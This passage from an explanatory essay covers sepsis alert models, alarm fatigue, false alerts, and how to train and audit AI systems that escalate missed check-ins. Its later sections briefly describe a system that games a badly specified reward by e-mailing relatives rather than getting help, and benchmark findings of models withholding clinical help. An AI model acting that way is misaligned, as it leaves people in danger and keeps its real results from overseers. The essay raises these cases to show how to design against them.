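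The averages even had an unfair advantage, because the researchers calculated them separately for patients who did and did not deteriorate, which nobody could do before knowing the outcome. But the comparison also favours the healthy values. The model was presumably trained with them, so filling the gaps any other way gives it inputs unlike its training data.

A cleaner test compared two new models that used no laboratory values. One used only vital signs and age, and the other also used an indicator of whether doctors had ordered blood tests. The indicator raised the AUROC from 0.831 to 0.849, a small gain that comes entirely from the doctors' decision to test.

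### "No test" for a neglected patient

Suppose Mr C's vital signs alone put his risk of deteriorating at 10 percent. In Sim and colleagues' data, a missing lactate result was about 11 times as common among patients who stayed well as among those who deteriorated. Dividing his odds by 11 would cut his risk to about 1 percent. A real model would lower it less, because doctors decide whether to measure lactate partly from vital signs that the model has already counted. But any reduction would be a mistake, because nobody has looked at him and his result would be missing whether or not he had sepsis. As with a dead motion sensor, the likelihood ratio is 1 and his risk should stay at 10 percent.

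Carrying old results forward can cause a similar error. If a patient had a normal lactate on Monday and nobody has repeated the test, the model still uses the normal value on Wednesday.

*Clinical Context Is More Important than Data Quantity* (2025) reports a second test of the Korean model, on 24,359 stays at another hospital. The model did about equally well for patients with many long-term illnesses and for those with few (AUROC 0.86 and 0.85), although doctors tested the second group less. The paper concludes that hospitals can use the model without ordering extra tests, but acknowledges that decisions to test vary between doctors and hospitals and can introduce bias. Employees of the company that makes the model worked on both Korean studies.

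The paper also describes a randomised trial of CONCERN, an American warning system based on how often and when nurses make entries in a patient's record. Nurses check more often on patients they are worried about. In the trial, the system reduced deaths, sepsis and the length of hospital stays, which is good evidence that monitoring these entries can help patients. But the entries can reflect a nurse's worry only if a nurse has seen the patient, and Mr C has had no nurse.

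Software could often tell Ms A and Mr C apart by checking when anyone last made an entry. If a nurse took a patient's blood pressure 20 minutes ago and a doctor has since written a note, the missing lactate probably reflects a judgement, but if the record has been empty for five hours, the missing test reflects neglect. A missing-signal alarm could go off when routine observations are overdue by the ward's own schedule, and show "no observations since 06:10" instead of a low risk score.

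Checking a model against hospital records would probably not expose its mistake about Mr C. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid and given antibiotics. If Mr C died without either, he would count as a patient without sepsis, and his low score would count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out sepsis that nobody treated.

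Relying on doctors' suspicions can also make an alert late. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second Epic model silently on 198,494 hospital visits in the Boston area. Its AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 using only scores from before the first lactate order. Precision also rose, which suggests that sepsis was more common in the remaining group, so the two results are not fully comparable. Performance did not drop when they used only scores from before the first blood culture or antibiotic order. They also cite a study of the first Epic model in which the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when only scores from before treatment were used.

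### The first hour

Epic advises hospitals to discard the second model's scores from a patient's first hour if no complete blood count is available, because those scores varied too much in its own tests. Some patients meet the criteria for sepsis within that hour, before they have a usable score. Wong and colleagues examined 227,091 visits and stays in four American health systems and excluded these patients. They set the alert threshold in each system so that the model caught 60 percent of the remaining sepsis cases.

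| Health system | Sepsis patients excluded for lack of a blood count | Share caught among the rest | Share caught if the excluded count as missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emory Healthcare | 9.8% | 60% | 54% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 15.4% | 60% | 51% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 20.0% | 60% | 48% |
| University of Michigan | 30.1% | 60% | 42% |

The excluded patients make up about 1,670 of the 9,070 sepsis cases, or 18 percent. An alert would have added little for some of them because staff had already recognised their sepsis. Meeting the criteria so early usually means that somebody had already ordered cultures or antibiotics. But a hospital that reads "60 percent sensitivity" and does not notice the exclusion will expect too much from the alert, especially if its blood counts are slow.

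The gap varies with how quickly a hospital can draw and process blood, so a hospital can narrow it without changing the software. Until the blood count arrives, the screen should show "no score yet: waiting for blood count", because staff could mistake a blank or a zero for a sign of low risk.

### How often the alert is right

The first Epic model performed poorly. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised alerts on 18 percent of stays and still missed 67 percent of the patients who developed sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies and found an AUROC of 0.65, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Part of the disagreement was over what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less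 accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise.

The second model did better than the first in all four of Wong and colleagues' health systems. It still raises many false alerts, and the number depends on what one counts:

| Health system | AUROC per stay | Flagged stays with sepsis | High scores followed by sepsis within four hours | High scores per correct one |
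|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 13% | 2% | 69 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 26% | 2% | 60 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 25% | 4% | 24 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 20% | 2% | 43 |

The third and fourth columns are both positive predictive values, and they differ because one patient can have many high scores. Suppose a man's score stays above the threshold for 24 hours and he then develops sepsis. This is one correct prediction when counted per stay. When counted per score, it is 16 correct predictions from the four hours before onset and 80 false ones from earlier.

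In the four systems, 3 to 7 percent of the scores not followed by sepsis within four hours were above the threshold. A hospital with 500 patients produces 48,000 scores a day, so it would get between 1,400 and 3,400 false high scores daily, too many for any hospital to act on each one.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated the second model on 31,951 stays at three Tufts Medicine hospitals in the Boston area. Measured per stay, the model had an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one, compared with an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one when measured per prediction.

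They argue that the usual per-stay measure is biased in the model's favour. For patients who developed sepsis, it uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores earlier false alerts. For other patients, it uses the highest score of the whole stay. But those stays were short, with a median of 4.7 hours against 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so the model had little time to raise a false alert.

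The Tufts result per prediction is also lower than the 0.72 to 0.86 in Wong and colleagues' study. Tufts used the general version of the model, whereas the other hospitals had retrained it on their own patients. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated the AUC separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results. Their average therefore excludes any increase in AUC that comes from sepsis being most common soon after arrival, when the model's scores are also highest.

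The number of sepsis cases and the model's measured performance also depend on how sepsis is defined. Among the same patients in the Boston study, Dutta and colleagues counted 5,832 cases under one standard definition, 3,881 under another and 2,366 under a third. The model's AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across these definitions. Thresholds also don't transfer easily between hospitals. The score that caught 60 percent of cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory.

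### What false alarms do to the people who answer them

So many false alerts could cause alarm fatigue among staff. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) had 138 students work on a demanding task while alarms went off, 25, 50 or 75 percent of which were true. About 90 percent of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so if a quarter of the alarms were true, they answered about a quarter. The others answered nearly all or nearly none.

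Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms is a poor strategy. If 75 percent of alarms are true, someone who answers them all is right 75 percent of the time, but someone who answers a random three quarters is right only 62.5 percent of the time. Matching is worse when missing a true alarm is serious. If 4 percent of sepsis alerts are true, a nurse who answered a random 4 percent of them would ignore 24 in 25 true alerts. Nurses probably don't go that far, because they can look at the patient before deciding and a life may depend on their response, whereas nobody was at risk in the experiment.

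Studies of people at work give mixed results. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 497 alerts warning American controllers that aircraft were getting too close to each other. Forty-seven percent were false, but controllers at centres with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and ignored no more of them. They often acted before the alert sounded. They were watching the same aircraft on radar, so they could quickly recognise a false alert. A ward doctor who gets a sepsis alert about a patient two floors away has to stop what she is doing to find out whether it is real.

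*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed more than a million reminders shown to 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at clinics in and around New York. For each extra reminder per visit, clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a given reminder, so someone who accepts 20 percent of reminders would accept 14 percent with one more per visit and about 10 percent with two more. Acceptance also fell by 10 percent for every five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient.

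Ancker and colleagues found no sign that clinicians got used to an alert, since acceptance of new reminders did not decline over the following months. This suggests that removing repeats would help more than redesigning old alerts to look new. But the study compared clinicians with each other, and those who get more reminders may differ in other ways. The researchers also cite contrary findings. In one study, responses to an alert that recruited patients for clinical trials fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks. An influential review found no link between the number of alerts and the share that doctors dismissed.

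Intensive care has the most alarms. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites a figure of about 820 a day for each patient, or one every 105 seconds, and research in which more than 80 percent required no action. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* is a before-and-after study with 60 nurses. A set of instructions on managing alarms cut the false ones from 552 to 255, or from 80 to 49 percent of the total, but effective responses rose only from 39 to 47 percent. The share of true alarms more than doubled, and the nurses' response rate should have done the same if they had matched it to that share, like the students.

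Much of the remaining hospital evidence is self-reported by nurses. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a review, found only seven studies that met its criteria, all of them surveys or interviews, with 389 nurses in total. In a study cited by *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93 percent of nurses reported that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. These reports are strong evidence that nurses find the noise a problem, but they don't show how many true alarms nurses miss.

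*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance than those who received fewer than 10. The reviewers warn that the study relied partly on self-reports from a single point in time.

In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, a clinician said of the sepsis flag at a Boston hospital, "I don't think I've ever caught new sepsis because of it." Another was willing to accept false positives for serious conditions. Both views can be reasonable, because a correct alert is useless to a doctor who already suspects sepsis but may still be valuable on a night when nobody has had time to check the patient.

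### Muting alerts, and what it costs

The simplest remedy is to raise the threshold, but then the model misses more patients with sepsis. Dutta and colleagues' most balanced threshold flagged 21 percent of all visits and caught 82 percent of sepsis cases, and about one in nine flagged visits involved sepsis. At every threshold, at most half of the flagged visits involved sepsis.

Many hospitals therefore mute further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first. With eight hours of muting, a patient can set off at most three alerts a day instead of 96. Wong and colleagues calculated that muting would greatly reduce the number of alerts but would not make the remaining ones more accurate.

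In Tuttle and colleagues' simulation, muting alerts for eight hours cut the AUC per prediction from 0.62 to 0.53, which is hardly better than chance. The model raises most of its alerts early. In the first two hours, 13.6 percent of scores are above the threshold, compared with 1.7 to 2.9 percent afterwards. People who eventually develop sepsis often have early false alerts, and the muting that follows blocks later, more useful ones.

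Suppose a woman's score sets off an alert at 10:00, and a nurse examines her and finds nothing wrong. The system then mutes her alerts until 18:00. She begins to get worse, her score passes the threshold again at 14:00, and sepsis sets in at 19:00. Muting reduces the staff's warning from five hours to one.

The simulation may overstate the damage. If it treated every muted score as a negative prediction, a patient who set off an alert at 10:00 and developed sepsis at 15:00 would count against the model during the muted hours, even though staff had already received a correct warning. Even so, eight hours is clearly too long to assume that nothing has changed, because an infection can become sepsis in an afternoon.

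Nurses who silence alarms by hand run the same risk. In *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, an intensive-care nurse described a colleague who had her back to a patient when his blood pressure suddenly fell. Somebody had silenced the blood-pressure alarm, so nobody noticed in time. The patient survived, but recovered less well than staff had hoped.

A more careful rule would lift the mute early if the score rose well above the level that set off the first alert, or if a new blood result came back abnormal. For the woman in the example, a quick rise in her score would then set off a second alert in the early afternoon. This rule would let through more false alerts than a fixed mute, and the Tufts simulation did not test it.

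Another proposal is software that learns which alerts each doctor tends to dismiss and stops showing them. This could remove many unhelpful alerts, but it would hide the most alerts from doctors who dismiss them too readily. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* found that both this method and ranking alerts by urgency had proved feasible only in single-site studies.

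Hospitals can also change who receives the alert. Wong and colleagues suggest that a nurse could check the patient at the bedside first, or that a team could review all flagged patients together. Per stay, staff had to check between four and eight alerts for each real case. A team working from a list can manage that, but a doctor would find that many on-screen interruptions very annoying.

### Whether alerts help patients

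Even inaccurate alerts can speed up treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes two randomised trials. In the first, which included 598 emergency patients with sepsis, the alert showed staff a warning flag and automatically messaged a pharmacist. Patients in the alert group waited a median of 2.3 hours for antibiotics, compared with 3.0 hours under standard care. They also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5.

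In the second trial, at a Thai hospital, an alert raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1 to 68.4 percent. The median time fell only from 50 minutes to 46. The hospital was already quick, so the alert probably helped mainly the patients who would otherwise have waited longest.

The evidence on deaths is broader but less certain. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19 percent lower risk of death with alerts, with a plausible range of 9 to 29 percent. If 15 in 100 patients would die without an alert, about 12 would die with one.

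Comparing death rates before and after a hospital introduces alerts can be misleading, because alerts change who is diagnosed with sepsis. Suppose a hospital diagnoses 100 patients a year, of whom 20 die. After it introduces alerts, doctors also diagnose 50 milder cases, of whom one dies. The death rate falls from 20 to 14 percent, even though the alerts saved no lives. Dutta and colleagues raise this concern about a study of the first Epic model, in which patients had 44 percent lower odds of dying of sepsis in hospital after the alert was introduced.

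Death rates may also have been falling already. *Digital innovation in healthcare* uses records from 718,000 patients at four English hospital groups between 2010 and 2020. Three of the groups introduced a sepsis screening tool, and their patients' odds of death were 5 to 12 percent lower afterwards. Once the researchers allowed for existing trends, the reduction was statistically significant in two of them.

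None of this evidence concerns deaths under the second Epic model. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure the model's effect on patients, and the model ran silently at Tufts and at Mass General Brigham, the Boston health system that Dutta and colleagues studied. Hundreds of hospitals now use it because of its AUROC and the hope that it will lead to faster treatment.

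## Training an AI system to escalate

To escalate well, an AI system needs more than a risk score, because it also has to decide whom to contact and when. It has to notice that something expected is missing, know how long it has been missing, weigh the innocent explanations, and choose the least intrusive step that would help if the person were hurt. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could be useful here because they can read things that sensors don't record, such as a note saying "at my daughter's until Sunday". Tests from 2025 and 2026 measure some of the skills needed to escalate well.

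### Noticing what is missing

Ordinary software can tell that a nine o'clock check-in hasn't arrived, because somebody has told it to expect one. Omissions that nobody listed in advance are harder to spot. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The best model averaged 71.2 out of 100 on F1, a score that is high only if a model finds most of the missing lines and most of the lines it names are actually missing. When the researchers inserted extra lines into poems instead, the three models they tested found nearly all of them. They suspect that a model's attention mechanism, which links each word to relevant earlier text, has nothing to link to where a line is gone. Putting a marker in each gap raised scores by 35.7 percent on average.

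Those scores are now out of date. In *Croissant Tasks* (2026), Claude 4 Sonnet scored 98.6 on poems and 100 on number sequences, but 44.7 on changes to computer code. On the code, it listed about 13 lines per document as missing when fewer than four were. With a vaguer prompt, it listed 26. In *The Text Uncanny Valley* (2026), Tong, Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 were far from perfect, and did worse when stray spaces broke up the words, as happens in badly scanned documents. Stronger models have come out since.

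A model that finds more omissions can also invent more. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), small models found 10 to 15 percent of the items missing from a list. A much larger model found 37.5 percent, but false additions to complete lists rose from about 1.1 to 5.5 per list.

In those tests the models had the full original or a well-defined list. A doctor's notes are closer to real life, because nobody has a perfect copy to compare them with. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested models that check AI-written notes against a transcript of the consultation. The models scored a flawed note below the correct version 79 to 94 percent of the time when the flaw was an added or altered statement, but only 50 to 63 percent of the time when it was a missing fact. Guessing at random would give 50 percent.

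Rewording the question and asking it eight times barely helped. Listing the facts in the transcript first, then checking whether each one was in the note, helped more. One version found 24.6 percent of the omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7 percent of the complete notes. Another found 36.9 percent, with false alarms on 6.2 percent. Most of the tests used a single family of models with little room to reason, so other models may do better.

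For a missing-signal alarm, this suggests giving the model a list of expected signals, such as the morning kettle, the post and the daughter's call, and asking whether each one has arrived, because those questions are much easier to answer than "Is anything wrong?"

### Knowing how long it has been

A language model has no internal clock and does not run between messages. If someone stops replying, the model receives no new text, so other software has to start the model when a deadline passes and tell it the time.

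*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three AI agents how long they had just spent on a task. Their estimates were close when they could see timestamps and similar clues. Without those clues, GPT-5.6 Sol was typically wrong by a factor of 5.4, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 by a factor of about 2.6. A model that was wrong by a factor of 2.6 could mistake five hours of silence for two hours or thirteen. Most of the error for the two GPT models came from short exam questions. On longer tasks, all three models were wrong by a factor of two or less.

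When the agents were asked to work for a set period, Astra finished within 5 percent of that time in 63 percent of runs, and Fable did so in 4 percent. A timer should therefore handle instructions such as "wait two hours and then check again".

A model can know the time and still fail to use it. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether models look up information again when it has probably gone stale. Without timestamps, 18 models agreed with human judgements about as often as random guessing would. With timestamps, none scored above 65 percent, where 50 is chance. The models looked things up more often as conversations got longer, which suggests that they were partly judging elapsed time by the number of messages. That would not work when someone goes silent, because there would be no new messages to count.

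Reminding the models to be aware of elapsed time did almost nothing. Training on pairs of responses, one of which people had preferred, brought large gains in the small open models tested. *ChronoState* (2026) instead supplies the elapsed time to the model as a separate trusted input outside the visible prompt.

### Speaking too soon

Most silences turn out to be harmless, so a system that considers innocent explanations will often wait. Language models tend not to wait. For *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded 35 group chats and had participants write 384 messages that an AI assistant could usefully have added. The participants then marked when each message would have been welcome. Fifteen models read the chats one turn at a time and had to choose when to send each message, and 46 percent of their choices came before anyone wanted it. People who had not been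 in the chats were too early 40 percent of the time.

The models chose an ideal moment to speak 19 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for people and 33 percent for the best model. When the models could read the whole conversation first, they reached 58 percent. In 93 percent of their written justifications for speaking, they argued only that the message was relevant. They almost never considered whether a later moment would be better. An assistant that reasoned this way about a missed check-in would treat "she may have fallen" as enough reason to call her daughter.

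False alarms add up when software repeats the same check. Consider a language model that checks a quiet flat every five minutes, or 288 times a day. If each check has a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, and the checks are independent, the model will raise a false alarm about every three and a half days on average. To match the 0.09 a day of Wilhelm and Wahl's program, the chance per check would have to be about three in 10,000. It is simpler to let the program watch for unusual silences and run the language model only when one occurs.

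Some benchmarks now score restraint directly. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) divides a person's day into moments when an assistant could intervene or stay silent, and scores each choice. *PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench* (2026) counts speaking as a false intervention when nobody needed help. If someone refuses help, an assistant gets full marks for a brief acknowledgement followed by silence, and one mark out of three if it keeps asking. That is a good rule when a woman says she is fine and sounds it, but it works poorly if she is lying on the floor when she says so.

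### What ChatGPT does now

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that can alert someone outside the conversation. An adult user nominates one person, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring detects that the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and encourages the user to reach out to them. A small team of trained reviewers then assesses the situation. If they agree that it is serious, the contact gets a short message by e-mail, text or app asking them to check in with the user. OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour.

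The message includes the general reason but no part of the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, the feature is not an emergency service. These rules are a cautious way to decide when to contact a third party on uncertain evidence. The user agrees in advance, a person checks the system's judgement, and the contact learns only what they need to act. These safeguards cause delay, and an hour is too long for someone who has just taken an overdose. The feature also protects only people who have set it up, and Chatterjee (2026) reported in *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* that doing so may be hard for someone already in crisis.

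Both OpenAI pages describe alerts about what a user has written, and neither describes an alert for a user who stops replying. That signal needs careful handling because people end most chats by simply leaving. Suppose ChatGPT asks "Are you safe right now?" in a group of worrying conversations where 5 percent of users are in immediate danger. If 95 percent of the users in danger don't answer, and 60 percent of the others don't either, an unanswered question raises the probability that a user is in danger only from 5 to 8 percent.

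An agreed check-in would be much more informative. If the user has promised to write by ten the next morning, and only 20 percent of safe users forget, a missed message raises the probability that the user is not safe to 20 percent. The user could also decide beforehand what should happen if the message doesn't arrive.

### Making silences to train on

Real emergencies are too rare to provide much training data, which is why Google used tourniquets to imitate cardiac arrests. For a home monitor, developers can cut the signals out of recordings of ordinary days. Wilhelm and Wahl did this to test their alarm. To train one, a developer could do the following:

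1. Choose a moment when the resident was at home, favouring the hours and rooms in which people tend to fall.
2. Delete every later signal that she caused, but keep the sensors' heartbeats.
3. In some copies, put back a few movements near the floor, because injured people crawl and reach for things.
4. Label the copy as an emergency, with the time at which it began.
5. Pair it with a harmless silence of the same length from the same home.

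The fifth step comes from *Speak When You See It* (Chen, 2026), which deals with assistants that watch someone cook through a head-mounted camera and say when a cooking step is finished or has gone wrong. Chen found that a timer could do well on the standard tests without using the video. On one benchmark, a rule that raised an alarm 25 seconds into every cooking step flagged mistakes better than any published system, though it never confirmed a finished step in time. A model trained on such data can also learn to rely on elapsed time instead of the video.

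To prevent this, Chen paired each training example in which the assistant should speak with an example in which it should stay silent. Both came from the same recording and had the same elapsed time. The pairing cut false alarms from 18 to 7 percent of checks. After training, the model could tell a completed step from an unfinished one in at least 90 percent of test pairs with equal elapsed time, up from 66 percent.

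A home monitor trained without such pairs would have the same weakness. If every simulated emergency lasts nine hours and every harmless silence lasts two, the software can learn to tell them apart by length alone. If the training also includes harmless nine-hour trips, the software has to learn to check whether she left by the front door.

Training data of this kind contains far too many emergencies. If half of the examples are emergencies, the model learns to start from odds of 1 to 1, but the real odds for the woman in the earlier example are 1 to 1,824 on any given day. Without a correction, the model would rate almost every unusual morning as a likely emergency. A developer can correct for this by multiplying the model's odds by the real starting odds. An estimate of 90 percent, or odds of 9 to 1, then becomes 9 to 1,824, or about 0.5 percent.

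### Putting the costs into the loss

During training, a *loss function* measures how wrong each prediction is, and the training process adjusts the model to reduce it. The usual one for yes-or-no questions is the log loss. If q is the model's output and y is 1 for an emergency and 0 otherwise, a *cost-sensitive* version is

loss = −w × y × log(q) − (1 − y) × log(1 − q).

The weight w makes a missed emergency more expensive than a false alarm. If the true probability is p, the output that minimises the average loss is

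q = w × p ÷ (w × p + 1 − p).

With w = 1, the best output is p itself. With w = 999, an output above 50 percent corresponds to a true probability above 0.1 percent, so the weight builds the earlier threshold for a phone call into the model.

That is convenient, but an operator may mistake the output for the probability that she is hurt. When that probability is 0.6 percent, the weighted model outputs 86 percent, and the operator may send someone to break down the door. A visit and a forced entry also have their own thresholds, so they would need separate models with weights of 99 and 19. It is safer to train one model with w = 1, so that its output is a probability, and apply the thresholds afterwards. Anyone can then change a threshold without retraining the model.

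### A reward with three prices

A loss on single predictions doesn't teach a system to ring first and send somebody later. For that, developers can use reinforcement learning, in which software tries sequences of actions in a simulator and training favours those that earn more reward. A reward for the woman in the flat could be

R = −k × H − Σ (r + i).

H is the number of hours between her emergency and the arrival of help, and k is the penalty per hour. The sum covers every step that the system takes while she is well. For each step, r is the penalty for the trouble it causes responders, and i is the penalty for intruding on her. Keeping r and i separate lets her set the penalty for intrusions, while the service sets the penalty for taking up its staff's time.

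Burdens are again measured in needless phone calls, and k is still 20. A call counts as 0.5 for the operator and 0.5 for her. A neighbour letting herself in with a key counts as 6 and 4, and a forced door as 10 and 40. The totals of 1, 10 and 50 correspond roughly to the earlier thresholds of 0.1, 1 and 5 percent.

In five years her sensor raises 164 false alarms and one real one. Assume she would lie there for 50 hours without help, a neighbour arrives within an hour, and a crew can force the door within half an hour. The chances that she misses a call and that the door sensor is right are the same as before. The table gives the total five-year cost of each of five policies, and the reward is the negative of that total.

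| What the system does at each alarm | Delay | Responders' trouble | Intrusion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Forces the door | 10 | 1,640 | 6,560 | 8,210 |
| Sends the neighbour | 20 | 984 | 656 | 1,660 |
| Phones, and sends the neighbour if there is no answer | 20 | 377 | 279 | 676 |
| Phones, and if there is no answer sends the neighbour unless the door sensor shows that she has gone out | 67 | 141 | 121 | 329 |

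With all three penalties, the policy that waits longest scores best. It sends the neighbour needlessly about ten times in five years instead of 49. Its penalty for delay is higher than the previous row's because the door sensor occasionally records her as out when she is on the floor.

Now suppose the developer penalizes the system only for missed events, so that only the delay counts. The best response to each of the 165 alarms is then to force the door. Breaking in every hour, without waiting for an alarm, would shorten the delay further.

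If the developer penalizes the system only for complaints, the only harms that count are the trouble to responders and the intrusion. Doing nothing then incurs no penalty, and no other policy can do better, so the system learns to call no one.

### When to hand the decision to a person

Software can also pass a case to an operator, who can ring round and ask questions. This is called *deferral*, and it is worth the operator's time when the software is unsure. Let h be the cost of the operator's review, s the share of real emergencies in which the operator decides to act, and e the share of false alarms in which the operator also acts. As before, B is the harm that acting averts and C is the cost of acting needlessly. Comparing deferral with doing nothing gives the lower threshold, and comparing it with acting automatically gives the upper one:

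lower = (h + e × C) ÷ (s × B + e × C)

upper = ((1 − e) × C − h) ÷ ((1 − s) × B + (1 − e) × C)

If B = 1,000, C = 50 and h = 2 for a forced entry, and the operator acts in 95 percent of real emergencies and 10 percent of false alarms, the software should defer to the operator whenever the probability of a real emergency is between 0.7 and 45 percent. The 9 percent probability after the neighbour's report is well inside that range.

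The range depends heavily on the operator. If alarm fatigue lowers s from 95 to 60 percent, the upper threshold drops from 45 to about 10 percent, and under the formula the software would break down doors above that level without asking anyone. A service in this situation would do better to send its operators fewer alarms. Estimates of s and e have to come from records of operators' decisions and the actual outcomes, and they will differ between a quiet Tuesday morning and a Saturday night.

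### Objections to training this way

Simulated silence can be more complete than real silence, because an injured person may keep setting off the sensors. The software may also learn from traces of the editing. If the developer accidentally deletes the sensors' heartbeat signals along with the movements, the software learns to treat missing heartbeats as an emergency and raises an alarm in every power cut. The fall detectors trained on staged falls missed many real ones, which shows how large the gap between simulated and real data can be.

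Chen's results suggest that choosing training data carefully may work better than using more of it. The model trained on 209 real videos confirmed 59 percent of correctly performed steps in time on a benchmark it had never trained on. A model built on the same base but trained on about 25,000 mostly synthetic examples confirmed 30 percent. For homes, this would favour using real harmless silences wherever possible and simulating only the emergencies. This wouldn't make the simulated emergencies any more realistic, so the few real ones on record are better kept for testing.

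Nobody agrees on how bad a needless visit is, which is another objection, but the best policy may be the same over a wide range of judgments. In the table, phoning and then consulting the door sensor remains the best of the five policies whether an hour on the floor is as bad as six needless calls or as bad as 165, and also if she minds intrusion six times as much as the example assumes. These judgments matter far more for forced entry, where her own view of the intrusion can reverse the decision.

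People who dislike putting a number on the trade-off between needless visits and delay can instead set a limit, such as two needless visits a year, and train the system to minimise delay within it.

The hardest objection to answer is that a system may learn to avoid blame instead of harm. Suppose the reward stops counting delay when the system sends a message, because the time of sending is easy to record. E-mailing the daughter at every alarm, with a penalty of 0.1 per e-mail, would then have a total penalty of about 17 over five years, lower than any policy in the table, even though she might read her e-mail only once a day or stop reading these messages after the first month. To prevent this, the reward has to count delay until somebody reaches the woman, so responders must report when they arrived. Deferral needs a penalty for the same reason, or the system will pass every case to the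 operator.

Training on user feedback can make a system escalate too rarely. If the software wakes a woman needlessly at three in the morning, she can give it a bad rating, but if it leaves her on the floor, she may never rate it at all. Training on ratings alone would therefore penalize almost only the errors that users complain about. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of what language models leave out of medical answers, found that some models gave much less clinical help depending on whether the user seemed to be a layperson or a doctor. GPT-4o gave laypeople less help, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 gave doctors less because they returned empty answers. Overcautious training is one possible cause, but the test measured only the answers. A developer can reduce the imbalance in ratings by also penalizing the system for every emergency it missed, including those that only a hospital or a relative reports.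 Records of missed emergencies are often incomplete, which also makes it difficult to check a finished system.

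## Checking that the system escalates well

A monitoring service soon learns of its false alarms, because someone checks on the client and finds her safe. It may never learn of an emergency that set off no alarm. The client's daughter may find her on the floor and call an ambulance without telling the company, or the client may get up by herself after six hours and tell nobody. Statisticians use the term *verification bias* for the error that results when people check mainly the cases where a test was positive. They count nearly all the test's hits and few of its misses, so they overestimate its sensitivity.

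Suppose a service monitors 500 people for six months, or 250 person-years. If emergencies happen at a rate of one per five person-years, there are 50 in that time. The system raises a timely alarm for 30 of them and misses the other 20. Staff check every alarm, but only two families complain about a missed event. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Where the count comes from | Caught | Known misses | Apparent sensitivity |
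|---|---|---|---|
| The service's own files | 30 | 2 | 94% |
| Ambulance records added | 30 | 11 | 73% |
| Hospital records added | 30 | 15 | 67% |
| Coroners' records added | 30 | 17 | 64% |
| All 50 emergencies | 30 | 20 | 60% |

The company could advertise 94 percent in good faith.

### Counting the emergencies that nobody reported

To add the middle rows, an auditor matches members' names, birth dates and addresses against the outside records, then checks whether an alarm had sounded before help came. Britain has plenty of records to match. NHS England's *Technology enabled care referral guidance* says telecare providers make about 2,600 calls a day to ambulance services, around 3 percent of all ambulance calls. The auditor has to exclude planned admissions and calls that an alarm prompted. The auditor also needs members' permission, which a service can most easily ask for at enrolment.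 Police files are less useful because forces seldom record what a welfare check found. The three people in the last row got up and told nobody, so they don't appear in any file.

The other remedy is to check a random sample of the days on which no alarm sounded. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* (Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues, 2024) gives an invented example of software that searches hospital records for a disease. The software flags 100 patients and passes over 1,000. Reviewers read 50 files from each group and find the disease in 49 of the flagged patients and three of the others. Dividing 49 by 52 gives a sensitivity of 94 percent. But each flagged file represents two patients and each unflagged file represents 20, so the software caught about 98 patients with the disease and missed about 60, which gives a sensitivity of 62 percent.

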